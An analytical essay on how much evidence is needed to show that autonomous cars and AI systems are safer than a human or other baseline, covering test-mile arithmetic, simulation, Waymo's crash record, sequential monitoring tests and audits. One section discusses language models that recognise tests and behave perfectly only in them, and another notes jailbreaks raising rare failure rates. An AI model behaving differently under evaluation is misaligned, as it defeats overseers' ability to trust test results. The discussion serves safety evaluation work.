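Let B be the number of crashes human drivers would have over the test distance, and let the fleet's true rate be k times theirs, so that it has kB crashes on average. Counts of rare, independent events have a standard deviation equal to the square root of their average. If the fleet were no safer than human drivers, its count would fall below B − 1.645√B only about 5% of the time, so an analyst can treat a lower count as evidence of improvement. For the real fleet to fall below that line 80% of the time, the line must be 0.84 standard deviations above the fleet's average:

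kB + 0.84√(kB) = B − 1.645√B

Solving for B gives

**B = ((1.645 + 0.84√k) ÷ (1 − k))²**

The table converts this into miles using the human crash rates that Teoh and colleagues found. Per million miles, these were 0.022 for fatal crashes, 1.49 for injury crashes and 4.06 for all police-reported crashes.

| True reduction | Crashes expected at the human rate | Miles, fatal crashes | Miles, injury crashes | Miles, all reported crashes |
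|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 596 | 27 billion | 400 million | 147 million |
| 20% | 144 | 6.5 billion | 96 million | 35 million |
| 50% | 20 | 900 million | 13 million | 4.9 million |
| 80% | 6.4 | 290 million | 4.3 million | 1.6 million |

Large improvements are much easier to detect than small ones. A developer could show an improvement with a modest trial if its cars prevented four in five injury crashes. If they were 10% safer, as in RAND's argument for an early launch, the technology would be obsolete before the developer could show a reduction in deaths.

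The test also causes harm. Detecting a 20% cut in fatal crashes would require the fleet to be involved in about 115 such crashes.

Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to show the same 20% improvement. Their figure is higher than 6.5 billion because their baseline death rate is about half as high. Their formula is slightly more lenient because it uses the fleet's own lower rate for all the random variation, which reduces the expected deaths required from 144 to 124. They also give 5 billion miles, but a test of that length would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. If a fleet's death rate matched the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths.

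Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 518 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Waymo's much larger fleet averaged roughly 150 million miles a year between early 2025 and mid-2026. Even at that pace, 6.5 billion miles would take 43 years. Waymo also did this driving after it had permission to operate. The baseline would change in the meantime, as it did between 1994 and 2013, when the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles.

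An authority can reduce the distance by testing only whether a fleet is no more than slightly worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock suggest this approach, which the Swedish breast-screening trial used for interval cancers. If the authority tolerated up to 20% more fatal crashes and the fleet truly had 20% fewer, about 1.8 billion miles would be enough. That is less than a third of the distance otherwise needed, but still far too much to drive before launch.

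### The argument from aviation

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy running continuously. They argued that running several separately written versions doesn't solve the problem, because the versions may share faults and showing that they fail independently would take just as much testing.

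Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if an observer starts with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. They also found that other evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar products, was too weak to justify much stronger claims.

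The argument is weaker for cars because the standard is lower. At 25 mph, the human rate in the IIHS data is about 0.55 fatal crashes per million hours, roughly 550 times the limit for aircraft software. A large fleet can therefore gather useful evidence about deaths within a few years, but most of it will come after launch. Before launch, a developer needs other evidence, and each kind depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

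### Counting more frequent events

Human drivers in the IIHS data had 184 reported crashes for every fatal one, so a test that counts crashes needs far fewer miles than one that counts deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply to the RAND report on an engineering mailing list, Bishop (2016) estimated that a million miles could be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016) answered in the same thread that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and just as often; a million miles in dry weather would be little evidence of how safely they drive on ice.

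Crashes are a good surrogate for deaths only if a fleet's crashes are about as likely to kill as human drivers' crashes. A fleet with 68% fewer crashes would cause more deaths than human drivers if each crash were more than 3.1 times as likely to be fatal. A car can also make injuries worse after the impact. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit the pedestrian and then dragged them about 20 feet. This would add one to a count of crashes, as any other collision would.

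The error can also be in the opposite direction. Waymo reports a larger reduction in serious crashes than in all injury crashes, so its injury record alone would have understated how much it reduces severe harm, and nobody could have known that before the serious-crash data were available.

Near misses are even more frequent. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes two measures of them. Time to collision is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes course or speed. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. These measures can predict crashes only if cars that usually leave wide margins also rarely fail completely.

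In the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt. They tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation. At marked crossings it never hit a pedestrian, and in 71% of runs it waited several seconds after the person had crossed. When pedestrians crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 79% of runs. An analyst who saw only its margins at marked crossings would have thought it very cautious.

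### Simulating dangerous situations

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. A developer can save time by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then giving each result less weight to compensate. This technique is called importance sampling:

**Estimated crash rate = total weight of the trips that crash ÷ number of simulated trips**

The weight of a trip is its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulation.

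For example, suppose a driver runs a red light in front of the car on one real trip in 100,000. The simulation includes such a driver on one trip in ten, so each of those trips gets a weight of 0.0001. In 10,000 simulated trips, the car meets 1,000 red-light runners and hits 50 of them. The estimated rate of these crashes is 50 × 0.0001 ÷ 10,000, or one in two million trips. Without the technique, it would take about 100 million simulated trips to see 50 such crashes.

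In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to challenge a car in this way, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. Liu and colleagues build on this work. At each risky moment, their simulation finds the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable, while the other vehicles drive normally.

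In about 3,500 simulated runs, Autoware crashed roughly three times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. It passed only six of 14 tests of basic driving skills. These results are useful evidence for rejecting a system, which takes much less testing to gather than evidence for accepting one. Even ordinary driving would reveal a system this bad, since it would have a 95% chance of crashing within 1,000 miles.

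The estimate is correct only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The rates are close partly because the researchers adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes resembled real ones. This match doesn't show how people would react to a car that drives unlike a human. Reweighting also can't add a situation that the simulation never produces, such as a citywide power cut.

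The researchers also gave Autoware the true position of every object instead of making it interpret camera and sensor data, so a car that would fail to see a pedestrian at night could still pass. They name the missing sensor data and the realism of simulated people as major sources of the gap between simulation and real driving.

Their separate test of basic skills also assumes that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. Autoware was a counterexample, because it sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout, but only when another vehicle was in a particular position relative to it. The test proved useful, since the developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. But the fault also shows that a car can pass two similar cases and fail one that lies between them.

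Track tests avoid some of these problems but provide few trials. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases that Liu and colleagues gave it on a closed track. If those cases were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four in similar cases. The researchers intended the test only to show that the method works with real cars.

### Carrying evidence over from an earlier version

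Developers seldom start from nothing. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate is before the new test, and then updates it with the results. The prior can include the record of an earlier version of the system. If that version drove m miles without a fatal crash and the new one has driven n, a simple way to combine them is

**Effective miles = n + w × m**

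where w runs from 0, if the old record is irrelevant, to 1, if it is as good as new data. Suppose the old version drove 100 million miles without a fatal crash. With w at 1, the new version needs only 36 million more to reach the 136 million that the rule of three requires. With w at 0.5 it needs 86 million, and with w at 0 it needs them all.

The new test provides little information about w, so choosing w is largely a matter of judgement. A developer will want a high value, arguing that most of the software is unchanged, but a small change can have large effects. For example, a Waymo update to how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users made the cars drive past stopped school buses.

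Rare bad updates can account for most of a fleet's average risk. Suppose 99 updates in 100 leave a fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes, and one in 100 raises it to 100 times the human rate. If the fleet drove the same distance on each update, its average rate would be about 1.5 times the human rate. A million miles of realistic simulation would probably expose the bad update, because it would cause 2.2 fatal crashes on average. An update that only doubled the fleet's rate would almost certainly go unnoticed over that distance.

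Short tests after each update are therefore good at catching severe faults and poor at catching mild ones. An authority could base w on how often the developer's past updates changed the rates of more common events, such as minor crashes.

### Extrapolating from a model's outputs

A language model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if asked again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, therefore get more information from each test query by estimating the probability p that the model responds with a given harmful behaviour. They then forecast how high p will be for the riskiest query in a much larger deployment.

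To make the forecast, they convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. These points often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to rarer queries. Here is an invented example in which the score rises by 0.5 each time queries become ten times rarer:

| Riskiest query in | Score | Probability of harmful output |
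|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

A developer who tests 1,000 queries would find none that succeeds more than 7% of the time, but should expect a larger deployment to include at least one that succeeds more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models in their main test, the figure was 72%, and forecasts were too low 34% of the time. That accuracy is impressive for so little data, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for an authority deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

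The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where it works badly. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

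A likely explanation for that example is that the larger group contained rare kinds of prompt that the smaller one lacked. A change in users can't explain it, because the researchers split a single set of prompts at random. Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate the problem of rare prompts with a model that is likely to comply wrongly with one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment with ten billion would contain about 100. If the model's answers to common prompts are unrelated to its answers to these rare ones, no forecast based on common prompts can work.

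One proposal is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On toxic prompts, where the training was designed to change the model as little as possible, the error typically fell by a factor of about three. An authority relying on such a model would need to test it with prompts the developer had not used in training.

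Other methods search for failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to text. The method draws answers from an unsafe model, then reweights them to match the model under test. With 500 samples, it can estimate a harmful-output probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. This probability is for a given query, so the developer also has to know how often users will send that query.

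Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into several less rare steps. A search that finds the worst tenth of responses, then the worst tenth from prompts similar to those that produced them, reaches the worst one in 10,000 after four such steps. This let them estimate probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. However, their prompts come from a mathematical procedure rather than from users, and they say the results are not estimates of how often a behaviour will occur in deployment. They also point out that OpenAI's simulation uses realistic conversations but becomes imprecise when failures are very rare.

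Real use can also change after the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, can make rare failures much more common. Suppose a model fails once in a million conversations, and then somebody publishes a jailbreak that works one time in ten. If users try it in one conversation in 10,000, it will add ten failures per million.

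### Systems that behave differently under test

All of these methods rely on a system behaving the same way in use as in tests, which might not hold if the model can recognise a test. Suppose a model identifies 90% of test conversations as tests and behaves perfectly in them. Of three million conversations without a failure, only 300,000 then provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about real use, however many tests are run.

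Even without this problem, a model's outputs in the laboratory are unlikely to show for certain how it will behave elsewhere or interact with users and other models, according to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They compared five fields, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that each combines probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Developers can't yet give such guarantees for a large neural network, because nobody specified its internal logic by hand.

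Engineers may be able to guarantee something about a simpler part of the system. For instance, they could check exhaustively that a separate speed limiter keeps a car below 15 mph in a mapped school zone. That would limit the car's speed in any collision there without requiring an estimate of the probability of a rare event, but it would not show how often the car hits children.

### Why Britain declined to set a number

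The Department for Transport considered requiring cars to achieve a set percentage cut in collisions or to perform like the safest y% of human drivers, but it left numerical targets out of its June 2026 draft principles.

Besides small fleets and late collision figures, the department cited problems with the benchmark. Safety varies between types of road, local data may be too sparse, and official statistics may not cover the full range of collisions. It also worried about setting a target so high that no developer could meet it. Authorisation can instead draw on simulation, track tests and trials on public roads.

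A standard based on the safest drivers would also have to define them by something other than their crash records. At the reported crash rate in the IIHS data, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has a crash about once every 25 years, so ranking drivers by their records would mostly identify lucky ones.

The argument about fleet size is convincing for deaths but less so for injuries. A British pilot with 100 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would cover four million miles annually. At the American rates used above, human drivers would have only 0.09 fatal crashes over that distance, so we could learn almost nothing about deaths from the pilot. Detecting a 20% cut in injury crashes would take 24 years, but detecting an 80% cut would take only about a year, or somewhat longer if British roads have fewer injury crashes per mile.

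A numerical test for injuries could therefore work for very safe systems, but a system that is good but not exceptional would probably fail it for lack of data. Collision figures also take time to accumulate, which is a stronger objection to setting a target for first authorisation than to setting one for expanding a fleet that already has a record.

The department's behavioural tests need far fewer miles, but good behaviour in a test is itself only a surrogate for low harm.

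## Monitoring and checking the claim after launch

Once a self-driving fleet is in use, data from the miles it drives can settle questions that tests before launch leave open. Waymo's record shows that questions about common harms are answered years before questions about rare ones.

| Outcome | Driverless miles | Crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% range) |
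|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 271.3 million | 1,024 | 183 | 15% to 21% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 271.3 million | 437 | 80 | 15% to 23% |
| Serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 1% to 15% |
| Death | 50 million | 1.1 | 0 | 0% to 335% |

The first three rows use Waymo's figures up to June 2026, and the last uses the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

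The benchmark for serious injuries would have to be more than six times too high before chance could plausibly explain the result. The largest disagreement between Waymo and IIHS, over injury crashes in San Francisco, is a factor of 5.3. Waymo's advantage on serious injuries is therefore secure, but its size is less certain.

The count of three crashes may also rise. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Even eight such crashes would be 86% fewer than expected.

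Later crashes suggest that the 95% reduction may not last. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach in which a car making a U-turn seriously injured a cyclist and threw their bicycle against a stationary Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* covers a November crash in Phoenix that left one person with life-threatening injuries. Three similar cases in Atlanta and Los Angeles bring the total to at least five in four and a half months. At Waymo's recent mileage, human drivers would have had about 16 in that time. But police may classify some of these injuries as less serious, and the database may have missed other crashes.

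### Counting deaths

Public reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving cars in driverless operation, all of them Waymos. The first was in January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents. The second killed a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, that September, and the third killed a man in Dallas in August 2026. The count excludes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, because a safety driver was at the wheel.

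Two of the three deaths happened before the end of June 2026. At the IIHS human rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about six fatal crashes. Two is a third of that, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. If the public reports have missed one crash, the count is three, and such a fleet would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The count is therefore some evidence that Waymo's cars reduce deaths, but it does not establish that they do.

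It also gives some reason to doubt that deaths have fallen by as much as serious injuries. If Waymo had reduced fatal crashes by 95%, it would have had 0.3 of them on average, and a 4% chance of two or more. This is weak evidence, because the IIHS rate is probably too low for the dense districts where Waymo often drives.

The count also does not show what caused the deaths. In Tempe, the motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle hit the rider less than a second later and fled, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing (2025). Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's federal crash report, which lists the crash as a fatality but assigns no fault. In Dallas, a car struck the man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*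 (2026).

An analyst who counted only the crashes that Waymo caused would have to exclude blameless human drivers from the baseline too. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviews 45 crashes to determine whether Waymo was at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 driverless crashes they counted. Comparing those 10 with the 203 crashes expected with human drivers would give a 95% reduction, but the 203 include crashes in which somebody else hit the human driver.

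*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) argued that the question was open. It is still open for deaths, but data since then make it hard to defend the same claim about injuries in the cities where Waymo has driven most.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Waymo has published comparisons covering 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, about 220 million up to March 2026 and 271.3 million up to June. An authority would also check a growing record repeatedly, which causes a problem if it uses an ordinary statistical test each time.

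A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the analyst looks at the data once. Each further look adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated that, when there is no real difference, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five looks, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. If an authority keeps looking indefinitely, that chance approaches 100%.

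This hardly matters when a fleet has had three serious crashes and human drivers would have had 58, but it matters a great deal for a new fleet whose record is close to the human rate, or for a small group such as cyclists.

### A test designed for repeated checks

Researchers who monitor vaccines have the same problem, because they want to detect a side effect within weeks rather than wait for a final analysis. *A Maximized Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Kulldorff, Davis and colleagues, 2011) describes a test that keeps its overall error rate fixed while data arrive. It builds on a simpler test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, and Wald's test is enough to show how the method works.

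Suppose an authority has authorised a fleet because the developer says it has half the human rate of injury crashes. The authority wants to know if the fleet is actually no better than human drivers. It proceeds as follows:

1. Before launch, it writes down the two possibilities: half the human rate, or the full human rate.
2. It starts a running score at 1. The score shows how much better the record fits the full human rate than half of it.
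3. It doubles the score after every injury crash, because a crash is twice as likely at the full rate.
4. It multiplies the score by 0.61 each time the fleet covers the distance in which human drivers would have had one crash. Driving without crashes fits the lower rate better.
5. It suspends the fleet if the score reaches 19, and confirms the developer's claim if the score falls to 1/19.

If the fleet has had n crashes where human drivers would have had B, then

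**Score = 2^n × e^(−B/2)**

The authority can convert this into limits on the number of crashes. The mileage below is based on the IIHS rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles.

| Crashes expected with human drivers | Miles driven | Suspend at | Confirm at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 million | 8 or more | Not yet possible |
| 10 | 6.7 million | 12 or more | 2 or fewer |
| 20 | 13.4 million | 19 or more | 10 or fewer |
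| 30 | 20.1 million | 26 or more | 17 or fewer |

Suppose the fleet has four crashes by the first row. Its score is 2^4 × e^(−2.5), or 1.3, so the authority keeps monitoring. With six crashes by the second row the score is 0.43, and with ten by the third it is 0.046. That is below 1/19, so the authority confirms the claim. If there had been 12 crashes by the second row, the score would have been 28 and the authority would have suspended the fleet.

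If the fleet really has half the human rate, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at £1, can't go below zero and stays at £1 on average. The chance of it ever reaching £19 can't exceed one in 19, or the average would be higher than £1. The authority will therefore wrongly suspend such a fleet at most 5.3% of the time, however often it checks the score. The same limit applies to wrongly confirming a fleet that is no better than human drivers.

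The test is also quick. On average, it confirms a fleet with half the human crash rate after a distance over which human drivers would have had about 18 crashes, and suspends a fleet that matches the human rate after a distance over which they would have had about 15. An equally reliable single test at a date fixed in advance would need a distance equivalent to about 32 human crashes. A fleet 28% safer than human drivers falls between the two crash rates, so the authority could either suspend or confirm it.

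These guarantees protect only against chance errors, not against a wrong baseline. If the authority's estimate of the human crash rate were twice the true rate, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear to crash half as often, and the test would usually confirm it.

### Who should have to prove the case

An authority can mistakenly suspend a system that prevents harm or leave one in use that causes it. The burden of proof affects which mistake is more likely, especially while a fleet is small.

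A 100-car British pilot might drive four million miles in its first year. Human drivers would have about six injury crashes over that distance at the American rate. If the authority had to show at the 5% significance level that the fleet was worse than human drivers, it would need at least 11 crashes. A fleet with 1.5 times the human rate would have that many only 29% of the time, so it would usually stay on the road.

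If the operator had to prove that the fleet was safer than human drivers, the fleet could have no more than one crash in the first year. A fleet that crashed at half the human rate would have that few crashes only 20% of the time. Whoever bears the burden of proof in the first year will therefore usually fail to meet it, even when they are right.

It makes more sense to base the decision on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the system is harmful, H the harm it would add over the next year if it is, and G the harm it would prevent if it isn't. Suspending it does less harm on average when

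**p > G ÷ (G + H)**

If a harmful fleet would add 30 injuries and a beneficial one would prevent ten, the authority should suspend the fleet once p, the probability that it is harmful, exceeds 25%. Waiting for 95% certainty would delay suspension far too long. In the sequential test, the authority could suspend at a score of 4 instead of 19. This would catch harmful fleets sooner but could wrongly suspend up to a quarter of good ones.

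The burden of proof can also differ between decisions. An operator that wants to expand should have to prove its case, because the existing fleet will keep producing evidence in the meantime. The authority should need some evidence of harm before suspending that fleet, because suspension takes away a benefit people may already have.

A single event can sometimes justify recalling a whole fleet when every car runs the same software, because the other cars could make the same mistake. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all its autonomous vehicles in July 2026 after one drove into a fire scene obscured by smoke.

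### Utah's prescribing pilot

Regulators can authorise a system in stages, giving it more freedom as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

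The table shows how likely each stage is to reveal at least one harmful prescription, assuming one prescription per patient and a physician who recognises every error. The last column assumes 20 checks a week for a year, an illustrative figure.

| True share of prescriptions that are harmful | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | A year of weekly samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
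| 1% | 63% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 33% | 65% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 4% | 10% |

A clean record over the first 100 patients would rule out a rate above about 3% by the rule of three, and one over all 500 would rule out a rate above about 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly mild, but far too little for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000 if the system prescribed it wrongly.

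The order of the stages makes sense because the physician can stop a bad prescription during the first stage, when the authority knows least. From the second stage on, a patient may have used the treatment before anyone reviews the prescription. Reviewing prescriptions won't reveal harm that appears later, such as an allergic reaction, so the pilot also needs to follow up with patients.

These reviews measure the system's errors but provide no counterfactual baseline. If physicians disagreed with 2% of the AI's prescriptions, Utah would still need to know how often they disagree with other physicians' prescriptions. It could find out by mixing physicians' prescriptions into the weekly sample without telling the reviewer which are which.

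### Caps on fleet size

A cap on the number of cars is the equivalent of Utah's patient limits. It slows the rate of crashes but doesn't seem to change how many people are hurt before the sequential test identifies a fleet that is no better than human drivers. The test needs about 15 crashes on average to do this, which a large fleet reaches in weeks and a small one in years.

Capping fleet size limits the number of crashes that can happen before the authority has the reports it needs to act. Suppose the authority learns of each crash after two months, and each car drives 40,000 miles a year. At the human crash rate, a fleet of 100 cars would have about one more injury crash before the authority could react, while a fleet of 4,000 would have about 40. Faster reporting would therefore justify a higher cap.

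The other reason is common-cause failure. If a bad update caused an injury crash in 1% of cars before the operator withdrew it, the smaller fleet would have one such crash and the larger fleet would have 40. An authority could let a fleet double each time it passes the test, as long as the city could cope if every car stopped at once.

### When an update should restart the count

Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases because splitting the data would reduce statistical power. It says researchers routinely do this with other safety systems, and recent miles dominate the total. Of its driverless miles up to June 2026, 37% came from the last six months of that period.

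Waymo now drives enough miles to compare software releases on some outcomes. It drives about 17 million miles a month. Over two months of that driving, its benchmark implies that human drivers would have roughly 128 injury crashes, only seven of them serious. An authority could therefore judge a two-month-old release only on injuries, and would have to rely on data from older versions to assess deaths.

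A long record can make a bad update harder to detect. Suppose a fleet has had 50 crashes where human drivers would have had 100, so its score in the sequential test is about one in five million. If an update then raised its crash rate to the human level, the authority would need almost six times as much driving data to detect the change as it would if it had reset the score to 1.

But if every update resets the score, an operator close to suspension could avoid it by releasing new software. Frequent resets also bring back the problem of repeated tests. With 12 releases a year, each tested to a conclusion, the chance of wrongly suspending a good fleet at least once could be as high as 48%. The authority could instead keep two scores, one for the whole record and one for the current release. It could suspend the fleet if the whole-record score reached its limit, and pause only the new release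 if the current-release score did.

When an update is meant to correct a particular fault, the authority should restart its count of that fault. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a June recall after several Waymos drove past ramp closures. Exposure should be measured here by the number of closures the cars encounter. If they wrongly entered one in 1,000 before the correction, 3,000 encounters without an error would be good evidence that the correction had helped. Counting injury crashes over so few encounters would provide almost no evidence.

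### What happens when developers set their own baselines

Carbon offsets show how badly wrong a counterfactual claim can be when the people making it choose the baseline. The developer of a forest project forecasts how much forest would disappear without it, then sells credits for the difference between that forecast and the actual loss. If the developer forecasts a loss of 100 hectares and the forest loses 30, the developer sells credits for 70 hectares. But if losses in similar unprotected forests imply a baseline of only 35 hectares, the project saved five.

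West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* by comparing 26 project sites in six countries with similar areas that had no project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Among projects with enough data, only about 6% of the expected credits represented real reductions. A review of several kinds of project, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024), put the figure below 16%.

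Defenders of the projects dispute how West and colleagues chose the comparison areas, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An inflated baseline also does not prove dishonesty, because a developer who earns more from a higher baseline can overstate the benefit through a choice among several defensible methods, without inventing any data.

Driverless cars differ because human drivers keep having crashes that outsiders can count, but the choice of baseline has a similar effect on the estimated number of injuries prevented. If San Francisco paid operators for each injury crash prevented, Waymo would earn about six times as much with its own baseline as with the IIHS baseline. Parts of Waymo's baseline are probably more accurate, but an operator shouldn't choose the baseline.

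Verra, the largest registry of voluntary carbon credits, released a method in 2023 under which it allocates each forest project a share of the deforestation forecast for its region, so developers no longer write their own baselines. A transport authority could likewise publish one human crash rate for each city and type of road, and require every operator to use it as the baseline.

### Reports and raw records

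An authority can't calculate a crash rate without mileage, and American companies don't have to publish their mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

Besides monthly mileage from every company, Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to:

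- mark the most complete report of each crash, so that analysts don't have to remove duplicates themselves
- record who or what was driving immediately before impact, and distinguish remote driving from remote advice
- use the same injury scale as police crash databases
- describe damage in standard categories, and stop companies from redacting a whole narrative

These changes would cost little compared with reading every narrative by hand, which Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

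Changes to reporting rules can also create false trends. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the crashes in their sample too minor for a person to report. NHTSA's higher damage thresholds since June 2025 could therefore sharply reduce company reports even if driving doesn't change. NHTSA also dropped postcodes from its form that June and restored them in September, according to Waymo. An analyst who relies on federal reports alone can't match that summer's crashes to districts.

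Insurers could provide a check that doesn't depend on these forms. NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before insurers price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

### Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states the assumptions behind a comparison before anyone interprets the data. It covers the outcome, exposure, operating domain, comparator and how the data were generated. An authority could add the limits for suspension, how software updates will be treated and a plan for changes in reporting rules.

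Waymo already does part of this. It publishes benchmarks in advance, including one for fatal crashes, and says it will test an outcome once it has enough miles to detect a difference. But it has changed its methods over the years, sometimes for good reasons. An authority could allow improvements but require the operator to publish results under both the old and new methods, so that readers can see how much of a change in the results comes from the cars rather than the method.

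Outsiders can reproduce Waymo's calculations from the crash identifiers and local mileage it releases, but they can't tell from those files whether the mileage is right or a crash is missing. This is a concern because Cruise failed to fully report the 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and NHTSA later imposed a consent order on the company.

An auditor could compare a sample of odometer readings with the reported mileage, and search police and hospital records for crashes the company left out. If the company had omitted 5% of its crashes, checking 60 crashes chosen at random from those records against its reports would give a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. Independent researchers should then repeat the analysis from the original records, while protecting passengers' privacy.

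Britain could make such checks in the annual report that the transport secretary must publish on how authorised vehicles perform, including whether they meet both of the Act's aims. The Department for Transport can demand data and penalise failures, but it is still developing its monitoring framework, so it can choose the baseline before any results exist. It should choose a sequential test at the same time, because running an ordinary 5% test in each report would give about a 19% chance of a false alarm over ten years.

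Outside checking is at an earlier stage for developers of general-purpose models. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

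An audit of internal controls can show whether a company follows its own safety procedures. To check a claim that a model adds little risk, an auditor would also need the company's usage data, its records of misuse and the results for the baseline it chose.
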